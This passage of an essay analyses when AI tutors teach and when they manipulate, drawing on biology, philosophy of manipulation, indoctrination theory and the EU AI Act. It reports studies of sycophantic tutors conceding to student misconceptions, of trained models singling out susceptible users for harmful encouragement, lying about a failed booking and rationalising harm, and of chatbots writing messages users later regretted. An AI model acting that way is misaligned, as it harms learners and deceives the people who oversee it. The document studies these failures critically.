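The learning clause requires knowledge, so a new belief in a false theory does not satisfy it. But an observer who has only the ratings from before and after the conversation cannot tell whether the person moved toward a true belief or a false one, so someone has to check the claims independently.

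Checking claims one by one may not be enough. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it still lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.0 points when arguing against it and raised belief by 4.6 when arguing for it. A fact-checking model rated only about one in 17 of GPT-4o's claims in favour of conspiracies as clearly false, though about nine in ten of the theories were false. The few false claims may explain part of the increase. If true claims caused the rest, people learned true facts and drew a worse conclusion from them, so the model taught the facts but not the conclusion.

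Political persuasion also has this problem, and people disagree about which conclusion is better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade British adults on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

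Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. If we take 25 and ten as round figures, the listener heard about twice as many true claims when the model was told to use information, but more than four times as many false ones. The false claims seem to be a by-product, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

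Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, so a lasting change of mind is not necessarily learning. Even if every claim had been true, the criterion could credit the model only with teaching those facts. The political dispute is partly about whether a listener is better off for supporting a new housing policy. We also can't assume that human opponents will balance a one-sided AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with human persuaders who included four world champion debaters.

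### Teaching a taste or a value

A student likes long, ornate sentences. For a term, a writing tutor praises her plain ones and gently questions the rest. By June she writes plainly and prefers it. Her essays have fallen from 7 out of 10 to 4 if judged by her January taste, but risen from 3 to 8 if judged by her June taste, so whether the tutoring improved her writing depends on which taste is used to score it.

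The tutor changed its behaviour for the student and gained nothing at the time, but whether she acquired a *skill* depends on whether plain prose is better. The repaired criterion cannot be applied until someone chooses a standard for judging whether she benefited. Prose style has no equivalent of fitness, which biologists can use to measure a pup's gain regardless of what the pup likes, and to identify the loss to Trivers's child who learns to share. The student's present approval of the change is not enough, because she would also approve if the tutor had manipulated her taste.

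If she can now spot an ambiguous pronoun or predict which sentence readers will misunderstand, she has gained an ability that a test could confirm. That part of the lesson can count as teaching under the criterion, with the preference left undecided. This seems right, since no measurement of her writing could show which preference she ought to have.

A tutor can pass on a way of seeing things even when it seems only to be helping with wording. In *From Explanatory Closure to Constrained Narrative*, Guo, Duan and Wang analysed four conversations between ChatGPT and an invented student writing about how museums represent Indigenous peoples. In one, the student asks for a more academic version of a hesitant reflection. ChatGPT writes a polished argument about "interpretive authority", and she asks how to tell which ideas are still hers. ChatGPT then invites her to identify her own main ideas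 and redraft them. The conversations show how this can happen, but no real student took part, so they can't show how often it happens or what students learn.

Sharma and colleagues take the stricter view that people must discover their own values, and that an AI which substitutes its judgement for the user's risks disempowering them, even when the intent is good. This is too strict as a rule for every teacher, since parents teach children to be honest without waiting for them to discover honesty. The rule is more persuasive for a product used by millions of adults who have not asked for moral instruction.

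Some adults do ask an AI what they should do. Researchers used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with it in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that *could* leave users with distorted beliefs, or with judgements or actions that were not really their own. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Users asked "am I wrong" or "what should I do", and Claude called partners "toxic" or wrote messages that users appeared to send word for word. In about 50 instances, users had sent such messages, and many soon regretted it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says that Claude's influence in such matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

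The learning clause correctly excludes much of this, because someone who comes back for the next message without getting better at writing one has not been taught. But unlike the gardener, these users got what they asked for, so the lack of teaching does not show that Claude manipulated them. The study also looked at conversations one at a time and usually could not observe what users did next.

### A tutor that gives way

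The ninth-grader insists that −8 metres is a possible width because her notes say a quadratic always has two answers, and she asks the tutor not to tell her she is wrong. The tutor says that her answer makes sense too.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses a benchmark of 360 misconceptions from six subjects to measure how often tutors do this. In each conversation, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student presses the tutor to agree. The student may cite notes or a teacher, plead not to be told they are wrong, or use advanced terms that do not belong in the lesson. The tutors, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave way in 14.1% of 4,529 replies.

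The two models gave way at almost the same overall rate but had different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 gave way to 18.1% of emotional appeals and 7.7% of misplaced technical arguments, while Claude gave way to 8.9% and 17.9%. Both gave way to about one in six appeals to authority.

The true rate may be higher, because giving way politely is easy to mistake for tact. GPT-5.2 was also one of the two judges, and it flagged none of its own replies, although 322 of them were labelled as giving way in the final count. When the researchers checked 98 replies that both judges had labelled alike, they found ten more failures that both had passed. The researchers settled doubtful cases by their own judgement, so another team might label some of them differently.

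A tutor that endorses −8 metres fails the learning clause, so it is not teaching, no matter who benefits. This is the right verdict on that reply, but the whole course is harder to judge. Kasneci and Kasneci consider the objection that blunt correction makes some learners give up, so softening it may be good teaching. They reply that tact is fine, but that a tutor fails when it validates or blurs an error it ought to correct.

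That is a good standard for a reply, but the learning clause compares outcomes, so the result depends on what the tutor is compared with. If the student would have stayed with a firmer tutor, giving way lost her a correction. If she would have quit, giving way may have kept her for 20 more lessons, including one that corrected the mistake. Without any tutor, she would have gone on believing her notes, though perhaps less confidently. The benchmark measured replies, not learning or persistence, so it can't show which comparison is realistic. Still, a tutor could often keep her by being kind while holding to the right answer, and TUM's *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026) recommends that developers reward this.

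### A tutor that treats susceptible users differently

A tutor that adapts to its students can also learn which of them to exploit. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as taking drugs. Most rewarded good advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to identify them from the information it had about them, and it encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

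Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the change. Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour very little but improved the model's scores on such tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In one where the model could not complete a travel booking, the filter stopped it from lying about having succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. When allowed to write out their reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

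Now suppose that a company trains an algebra tutor on students' ratings. It teaches 98 students in every hundred well, and their scores rise by five points. The other two reward flattery and finished answers, and their scores fall by 20. The average gain is

(98 × 5 − 2 × 20) / 100 = 4.5 points

If the other clauses hold, a trial that reports this average will count the tutor as teaching, which is wrong for the two students it harms. The behaviour clause does not rule this out, because adult meerkats, which do teach, also adjust their behaviour to each pup. The repaired criterion does better if we apply it to each student, because these two would reward the tutor even though its replies did them no good, so in their case the tutor fails the criterion. As Thornton and McAuliffe argued about slow learners, the criterion can apply to individuals. But a trial with 500 students would include only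 about ten whom the tutor harms, and researchers would have to know which ones to look for.

The researchers found similar harmful behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. But all the users in these experiments were simulated, so the researchers did not establish whether real users would produce it. Sharma and colleagues later found that part of the incentive exists in practice. Among conversations with Claude that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, perhaps because they had not noticed that the beliefs were false.

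They also tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer and which developers use to train chat models. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, then had the preference model choose among them. Its choices barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Training on this preference model would therefore do little to correct the problem, but would not strongly encourage it.

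Claude's conversations with more vulnerable people had more potential for disempowerment, but this does not show that deployed models single out vulnerable users, because such people may ask for different things. To test for targeting, researchers could send a model the same request many times and vary only the signs that the user is vulnerable.

### Why the verdicts fail

The table gives the verdict for each case and the main reason it is difficult.

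| Case | Three clauses | Repaired criterion | Is the verdict right? | Cause of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor tuned for return visits | Met with a flat fee, not with advertising | Partly met | No clear verdict on the whole tutor; most single messages are easier | Unclear beneficiary, mixed effects |
| Lesson for someone who wanted the answer | Met | Depends on who pays and for what | Right to call it teaching, but this does not make it acceptable | Missing consent |
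| Persuasion by facts | Probably met for true facts | Fails if the persuader benefits regardless | Three clauses right about facts; repaired version can reject real teaching | Mixed effects; disputed good in politics |
| Teaching a taste or value | Learning clause unclear | Cannot be applied | Right to leave the preference undecided | Disputed good |
| Tutor that gives way | Learning clause not met | Not met | Right for the reply, uncertain for the course | Unclear baseline |
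| Tutor that exploits susceptible users | Met on average | Met for most users, not for the susceptible | Wrong if based on the average | Mixed effects |

Better evidence would resolve some of these difficulties. It is easier to tell who benefits from a tutor if the company discloses what it rewards in training, how it earns money and which changes it has rejected. If the baseline is unclear, a researcher can name an alternative, such as a firmer tutor, a plain chatbot or no tutor at all, and test against it. If the effects are mixed, messages, facts or groups of students need to be judged separately. Someone still has to decide how much harm to two students is acceptable for the sake of the other 98, and the criterion provides no way to weigh that harm against the benefit.

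More measurement will not settle whether a disputed outcome is good, or make up for a learner's missing consent. Even if a perfect trial showed that the writing student now prefers plain prose, it would not show that plain prose is better. The tutor might not have been entitled to the gardener's twenty minutes even if the trial showed that she will remember how to factorise for the rest of her life.

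## Other tests for manipulation, and what they decide

The biologists' criterion doesn't settle whether the gardener should have had a say in how she spent twenty minutes, or whether a tutor may change a student's taste. Philosophers who write about manipulation usually use the word in its ethical sense, so they begin with questions like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their definitions into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, as tricking the person into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or as applying pressure that falls short of coercion. Each definition misses familiar cases. The definition based on trickery, for instance, misses nagging, which involves pressure but no trick.

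### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as deliberately hidden influence on a person's decisions. An influence is hidden if the person is not conscious of it, or if it undermines usually reliable assumptions and so keeps the person from noticing it.

Their main argument is that this definition separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both open. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint knows why he did it. Someone who discovers she was manipulated learns that she acted on reasons another person had arranged for her, and feels like a puppet.

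On this view, manipulation can benefit its target. In one example, a woman who loves martinis but worries about her weight plans an evening of drinking. Her friends secretly arrange for her to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, although she agrees that she ought not to drink. If her friends had openly tempted her with martinis, they would not have manipulated her, even though she would have made a worse decision. By the same reasoning, a tutor could manipulate a student into learning algebra.

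The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can specify what has to be hidden, since few smokers know the psychology that makes a graphic health warning effective. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers don't need to know it, because they can assume the warning is there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings in order to turn smokers into drinkers, that assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden.

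A student similarly assumes that a tutor praises her because her algebra is good. The engagement tutor saves its warmest praise for when she seems about to leave, so its praise is a hidden influence. She can see that the cliffhanger is meant to keep her, so it is not hidden. Susser and colleagues judge Uber in the same way. Uber queues a driver's next ride before the driver has decided whether to go on working, which adds pressure but hides nothing. Its reminders about arbitrary earnings goals are also open, but they could become manipulative if Uber secretly timed them for when a driver's bills were due.

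The standard counterexample is a guilt trip. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) repeats a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels the trip. His methods are obvious to her, yet most people would say that he manipulated her. Susser and colleagues disagree, arguing that he coerced her if she could not resist, and that otherwise she just acted on a bad reason.

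This reply is consistent but has an awkward result for software. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied use plain words on the screen to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. It seems wrong to say that a lonely user who stays has either been coerced or just reasoned badly.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must stay hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. Governments might then teach people to spot manipulation instead of restraining the manipulators. But Susser and colleagues weaken this objection by also defining manipulative *practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could ban such a practice even if some students saw through it.

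The requirement that someone intends the influence to be hidden causes more trouble for AI tutors. If training on return visits produced the badly timed praise and nobody at the company noticed, nobody intended to hide it. The definition would then not apply, even though the student would be just as unaware of the influence.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes a definition that does not depend on hiding anything. A person manipulates someone if two conditions hold:

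1. The person aims to get the other to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The person disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the other has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Even if the father sincerely believes that New York is dangerous, he manipulates his daughter, because he chose guilt for its effect and did not care whether it showed her a reason to stay at home. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) calls this attitude indifference. Klenk had earlier called it carelessness, but that word suggested laziness, and manipulators often choose their methods with great care.

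The best argument for this view is that people can manipulate others with good reasons. Gorin (2014) explains in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that most philosophers have held that a manipulator must bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. But Gorin imagined a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because sound arguments win elections. Klenk thinks this politician is manipulating the voters, since she would switch to any tactic that worked better.

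Klenk's definition is the closest of the philosophical ones to the biological notion of manipulation, because it does not require intentions. Klenk asks what explains the choice of a method, and the explanation can be a function. YouTube's recommendation system, for example, has the function of keeping people watching, and it does not select videos to show anyone a reason to watch them. By the same test, the engagement tutor's praise counts as manipulation even if nobody planned it.

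The two approaches differ over persuasion by facts. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a model told to persuade people out of a conspiracy theory changed their minds about as much as one told only to inform them. Klenk's second condition would probably apply to the first model if it picked facts purely for their effect, but not to the second. A criterion based only on payoffs and effects could not distinguish the two conversations.

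The definition may be too broad. Parents often use whatever method works to get small children to put their shoes on, because the children can't yet follow the reasons. Klenk accepts that these parents manipulate their children and adds that manipulation is often permissible. This is coherent, but it means that classifying an act as manipulation no longer settles whether anyone has done wrong.

The same problem arises for AI tutors trained on results. Macina and colleagues rewarded their tutor for what a simulated student could solve afterwards. Training would therefore have reinforced any reply that raised the score, whether or not it explained anything. Explanations probably help a student with a new problem, but the reward did not require them. Klenk himself mentions the danger of too readily classing generative AI systems as manipulative.

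The result can also depend on the tutor's aim. When the tutor asks the gardener how she might write an equation, its questions reveal reasons for believing that the garden measures 5 metres by 8, but no reason for her to work this out herself twenty minutes before the shop closes. The tutor therefore passes if it aims to get her to believe the answer, but fails if it aims to get her to do the exercise.

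### Four axes for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They ask how researchers could measure each one, but do not settle on a single definition.

To find incentives, a researcher can draw a causal influence diagram, which shows how a system's decisions affect the world and, through it, the system's reward. The system has an incentive to control anything that lies on a path from its decisions to its reward. Two tutors might have these paths:

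reply → what the student understands → success on a new problem → reward

reply → how pleased the student feels → thumbs-up → reward

The first tutor has an incentive to change what the student understands, and the second to change her mood. In practice the paths overlap, since a cheerful student may try harder and solve more problems. The diagram also shows only that an influence would help a system meet its objective, and the system may never learn to use it.

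*Intent* is meant to fill that gap. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. They make no claim about consciousness. One proposed test is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether the system adapts. For example, researchers could retrain the engagement tutor with simulated students who always leave on time, whatever the tutor offers them. If the cliffhangers disappeared while the hints remained, that would be good evidence that the tutor had been using cliffhangers to prolong conversations.

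*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask students whether the tutor tried to keep them online, but the question may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand the system instead. For example, researchers could ask students to predict when the tutor will praise them. If students expect praise after correct steps but it follows signs of boredom, the influence is covert.

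Testing for *harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The simplest baseline is the person as she was before, but by that standard a student's learning would count as harm. Some have instead tried to estimate how people would have changed without the system. This approach has the same baseline problem as the learning clause, and someone must still decide which changes are bad.

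Some researchers avoid that decision by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a system putting mathematics exercises in the best order for learning has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without one. They add that a person can meaningfully consent to such influence.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, adopt a definition under which a system manipulates if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The definition does not require harm, so a tutor could manipulate a student for her own good, as the friends did in the martini example.

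Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people how they want a system to affect them. Meta could ask its users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. A writing tutor could ask a student in January whether she wants it to challenge her taste for long sentences, and her agreement would give it permission to try. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another.

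### Teaching and indoctrination

Philosophers of education have asked for decades when human teachers go too far. Lang (2007), in *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project*, says teachers have a perennial problem knowing when their teaching becomes indoctrination. According to *The concept of indoctrination*, "indoctrination" was once a neutral word that meant almost the same as "teaching", and it gradually became an insult. That paper also reports the philosopher McClellan's view that indoctrination is a counterfeit of teaching. In his view, it shares all but one of the properties of real teaching, and that difference changes the significance of the rest.

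There are several proposals for what that property is. Thiessen's *Teaching for Commitment* has separate chapters on the content of indoctrination, its methods and the indoctrinator's intentions.

Teaching is manipulative by a content test if the teacher presents doubtful doctrines as certain. Algebra lessons would nearly always pass this test, even if the tutor forbade questions. Teaching is manipulative by a method test if pupils accept answers without considering evidence or alternatives. But teachers use such methods for multiplication tables and foreign vocabulary, and few people object. Teaching is manipulative by an intention test if the teacher wants pupils to keep a belief whatever the evidence. That intention is hard to establish for a language model.

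The philosopher Israel Scheffler offered a more useful test in *The Language of Education* (1960). To teach, he wrote, is at some points at least "to submit oneself to the understanding and independent judgment of the pupil". The teacher must offer reasons that the pupil can assess, and answer when the pupil asks for more. Scheffler required this only at some points, so a teacher may drill multiplication tables as long as a pupil who asks why seven eights are 56 gets an explanation.

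To apply this test to an AI tutor, suppose a student lets w stand for the garden's *length*, although the tutor expected the width. She writes w(w − 3) = 40 and correctly finds w = 8. A tutor that submits to her judgement should recognise that her reasoning works and drop its own plan. If she then begs it to accept −8 metres as a width, it should refuse, because she has given no reason to accept it. Scheffler asks teachers to defer to what a student can justify, but the tutors that Kasneci and Kasneci tested often gave way to pleas like this one.

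For the student whose taste has changed, Scheffler's test gives better guidance than the biologists' criterion. The writing tutor may argue for plain prose if it explains why, perhaps by showing her a sentence that readers misunderstand, and leaves her free to reject the argument. It may not simply praise one style until she prefers it. By June, though, the tutor has partly shaped her judgement, so her agreement then is weaker evidence than her agreement in January.

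Scheffler's test excludes every animal teacher and most of what parents teach infants, because learners such as meerkat pups cannot ask for reasons. It therefore works better as a standard for teaching people who can ask for reasons than as a definition of all teaching.

### Must a tutor be a moral agent?

Anyone who applies these tests to an AI tutor assumes that it could pass them. One could object that tutoring a child means taking responsibility for her, which only a moral agent can do. A moral agent is a being that can understand moral reasons and answer for its conduct. A human tutor who pushes a tired student too hard can see that he has wronged her, and he can lose his job for it. A model can write an apology, but it is doubtful whether anyone is accepting blame when it does.

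The ants are a counterexample to the claim that only moral agents can teach, but not to the narrower claim about responsible tutoring, since nobody holds an ant responsible for anything. A better reply to the narrower claim is that the responsibility can belong to people. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictably those systems behave. Schools and parents can also choose which tutor to use and when to stop using it.

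This reply works only if those people know what the tutor is doing. No company reads millions of conversations, and a parent may not notice that dinner is getting later. So the objection is a good argument for keeping a human teacher involved, as the schools in Sierra Leone did when they used Guided Learning. But it counts equally against the hinting tutor and the engagement tutor, so it does not help anyone choose between them.

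### What developers and governments require

Developers and governments have adopted rules that draw on several of these tests. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of the model's own agenda, including by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. The engagement tutor's agenda is arguably its maker's, so this rule alone may not cover that tutor.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. Its version of the hiddenness test is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The constitution's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection, and its example is someone who wants a piece of code but not a lesson in writing it. The gardener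 is in the same position, so Claude should give her the dimensions unless she has said that she wants to improve her algebra.

In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited some manipulative systems since February 2025. The main prohibition applies when all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
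- People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Few tutors would meet the last condition, significant harm. A late dinner doesn't qualify, although a year of lost sleep might. A separate prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, such as a ninth-grader's, but it also requires significant harm.

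Article 5 also bans most systems that infer students' emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, in educational institutions. The ban probably wouldn't cover a tutor that only detects that a student's written answers are getting shorter.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it is transparent, respects people's autonomy, and gives them accurate information to help them decide for themselves. This test is closer to Scheffler's account than to the biologists', because it concerns the persuader's methods rather than who benefits.

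Franklin and colleagues criticised the version of Article 5 that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 for protecting only behaviour. A system could change people's preferences now and affect their behaviour much later. The final text still refers to behaviour, so it would be hard to apply to a tutor that changed a student's taste without changing any particular decision.

They also proposed that a decision should count as informed only if the person understands the matter, has accurate information, is free from manipulation and understands the AI's influence. This would make the law partly circular. Article 5 identifies harmful manipulation by its effect on informed decisions, so a court could not also define an informed decision as one free from manipulation.

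Krook doubts that the Act's transparency rules will prevent the slower kinds of harm. People can become emotionally attached to a chatbot they know is a machine, and there is some evidence that labelling it as AI deepens their trust. If so, a student would need to know what her tutor does to keep her using it, as well as that it is an AI.

The UK's Department for Education revised its product safety standards for generative AI in January 2026. The standards now treat manipulation and pupils' cognitive development as separate subjects. Separating them is sensible because a product can do well on one and badly on the other.

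Developers have also begun to test models for manipulation. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities its safety framework covers. The addition applies to models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A tutor that took twenty minutes from each of a million students would fall far below that threshold.

### Where the tests disagree

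The table applies three of the tests to the six problem cases for the biologists' criterion. It omits Carroll and colleagues' axes, which describe what to measure but don't produce one overall verdict.

| Case | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons | Scheffler's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor tuned for return visits | Manipulation where the tutor deliberately hides why it praises or when | Manipulation where the company kept a message only because it raised visits | Hints pass if the tutor can explain them |
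| Lesson for someone who wanted the answer | Not manipulation, because the refusal is open | Depends on whether the aim is belief or practice | Passes on the algebra, silent on her time |
| Persuasion by facts | Not manipulation if people know the model's aim | Depends on why the model chose those facts | Passes if the model answers objections |
| Teaching a taste or value | Manipulation if the tutor conceals its aim | Manipulation if the tutor praises without explaining | Passes if the student can weigh the reasons and refuse |
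| Tutor that gives way | Manipulation only if someone meant to hide why it agrees | Manipulation if it agrees only to please | Fails |
| Tutor that exploits susceptible users | Manipulation if someone meant to hide the different treatment | Manipulation | Fails for those users |

These tests work better than an average exam score in the last case, because they apply to each influence on each person. A tutor that flatters two students in a hundred manipulates those two under Klenk's definition, however well the other 98 do. The tests are worse at showing whether students learn, since a tutor could be open, give reasons for everything and welcome objections without teaching anyone algebra.

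The tests disagree most sharply when a tutor uses a hidden method that works. Suppose a charity runs an algebra tutor at a loss, and its donors renew their grants only if former students go on to benefit from their mathematics. When a student's replies grow short, the tutor gives her an easier problem. She solves it, thinks she is improving and works for another ten minutes. Everything the tutor tells her is true. She learns to factorise a month sooner than she otherwise would have, which later helps her qualify as a surveyor. Nobody has told her how the tutor picks its problems, because the charity fears the method would stop working if she knew.

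This is teaching under the repaired biological criterion. The tutor changes what it does for a beginner, the charity gains nothing at the time, the student learns, and the charity benefits only because she learns. It is also not manipulation in the narrow biological sense, since she ends up better off. A defender of this verdict could add that adult meerkats adjust the difficulty of prey without the pups knowing, and that human teachers often ask an easy question when a class is flagging.

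Susser and colleagues would have to call it manipulation. The student assumed that the next problem depended on her algebra, when it depended on her mood, and the charity deliberately hid this from her. Klenk would probably agree, because the tutor chose the easy problem to keep her working, whether or not it gave her a reason to continue. Both could still accept that she learned algebra and that the charity meant well.

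The two sides are answering different questions, and the tutor can be both a teacher and a manipulator. The charity could remove most of the conflict by telling students at the start that the tutor will sometimes offer an easier problem when they seem tired. To test whether this disclosure makes the tutor less effective, it could tell a random half of the students and compare how long each half works and how much it learns. Costello and colleagues found that a model was nearly as persuasive when they warned people that it would try to change their minds. If disclosure weakens the tutor's method as little, the charity has little reason to hide it.
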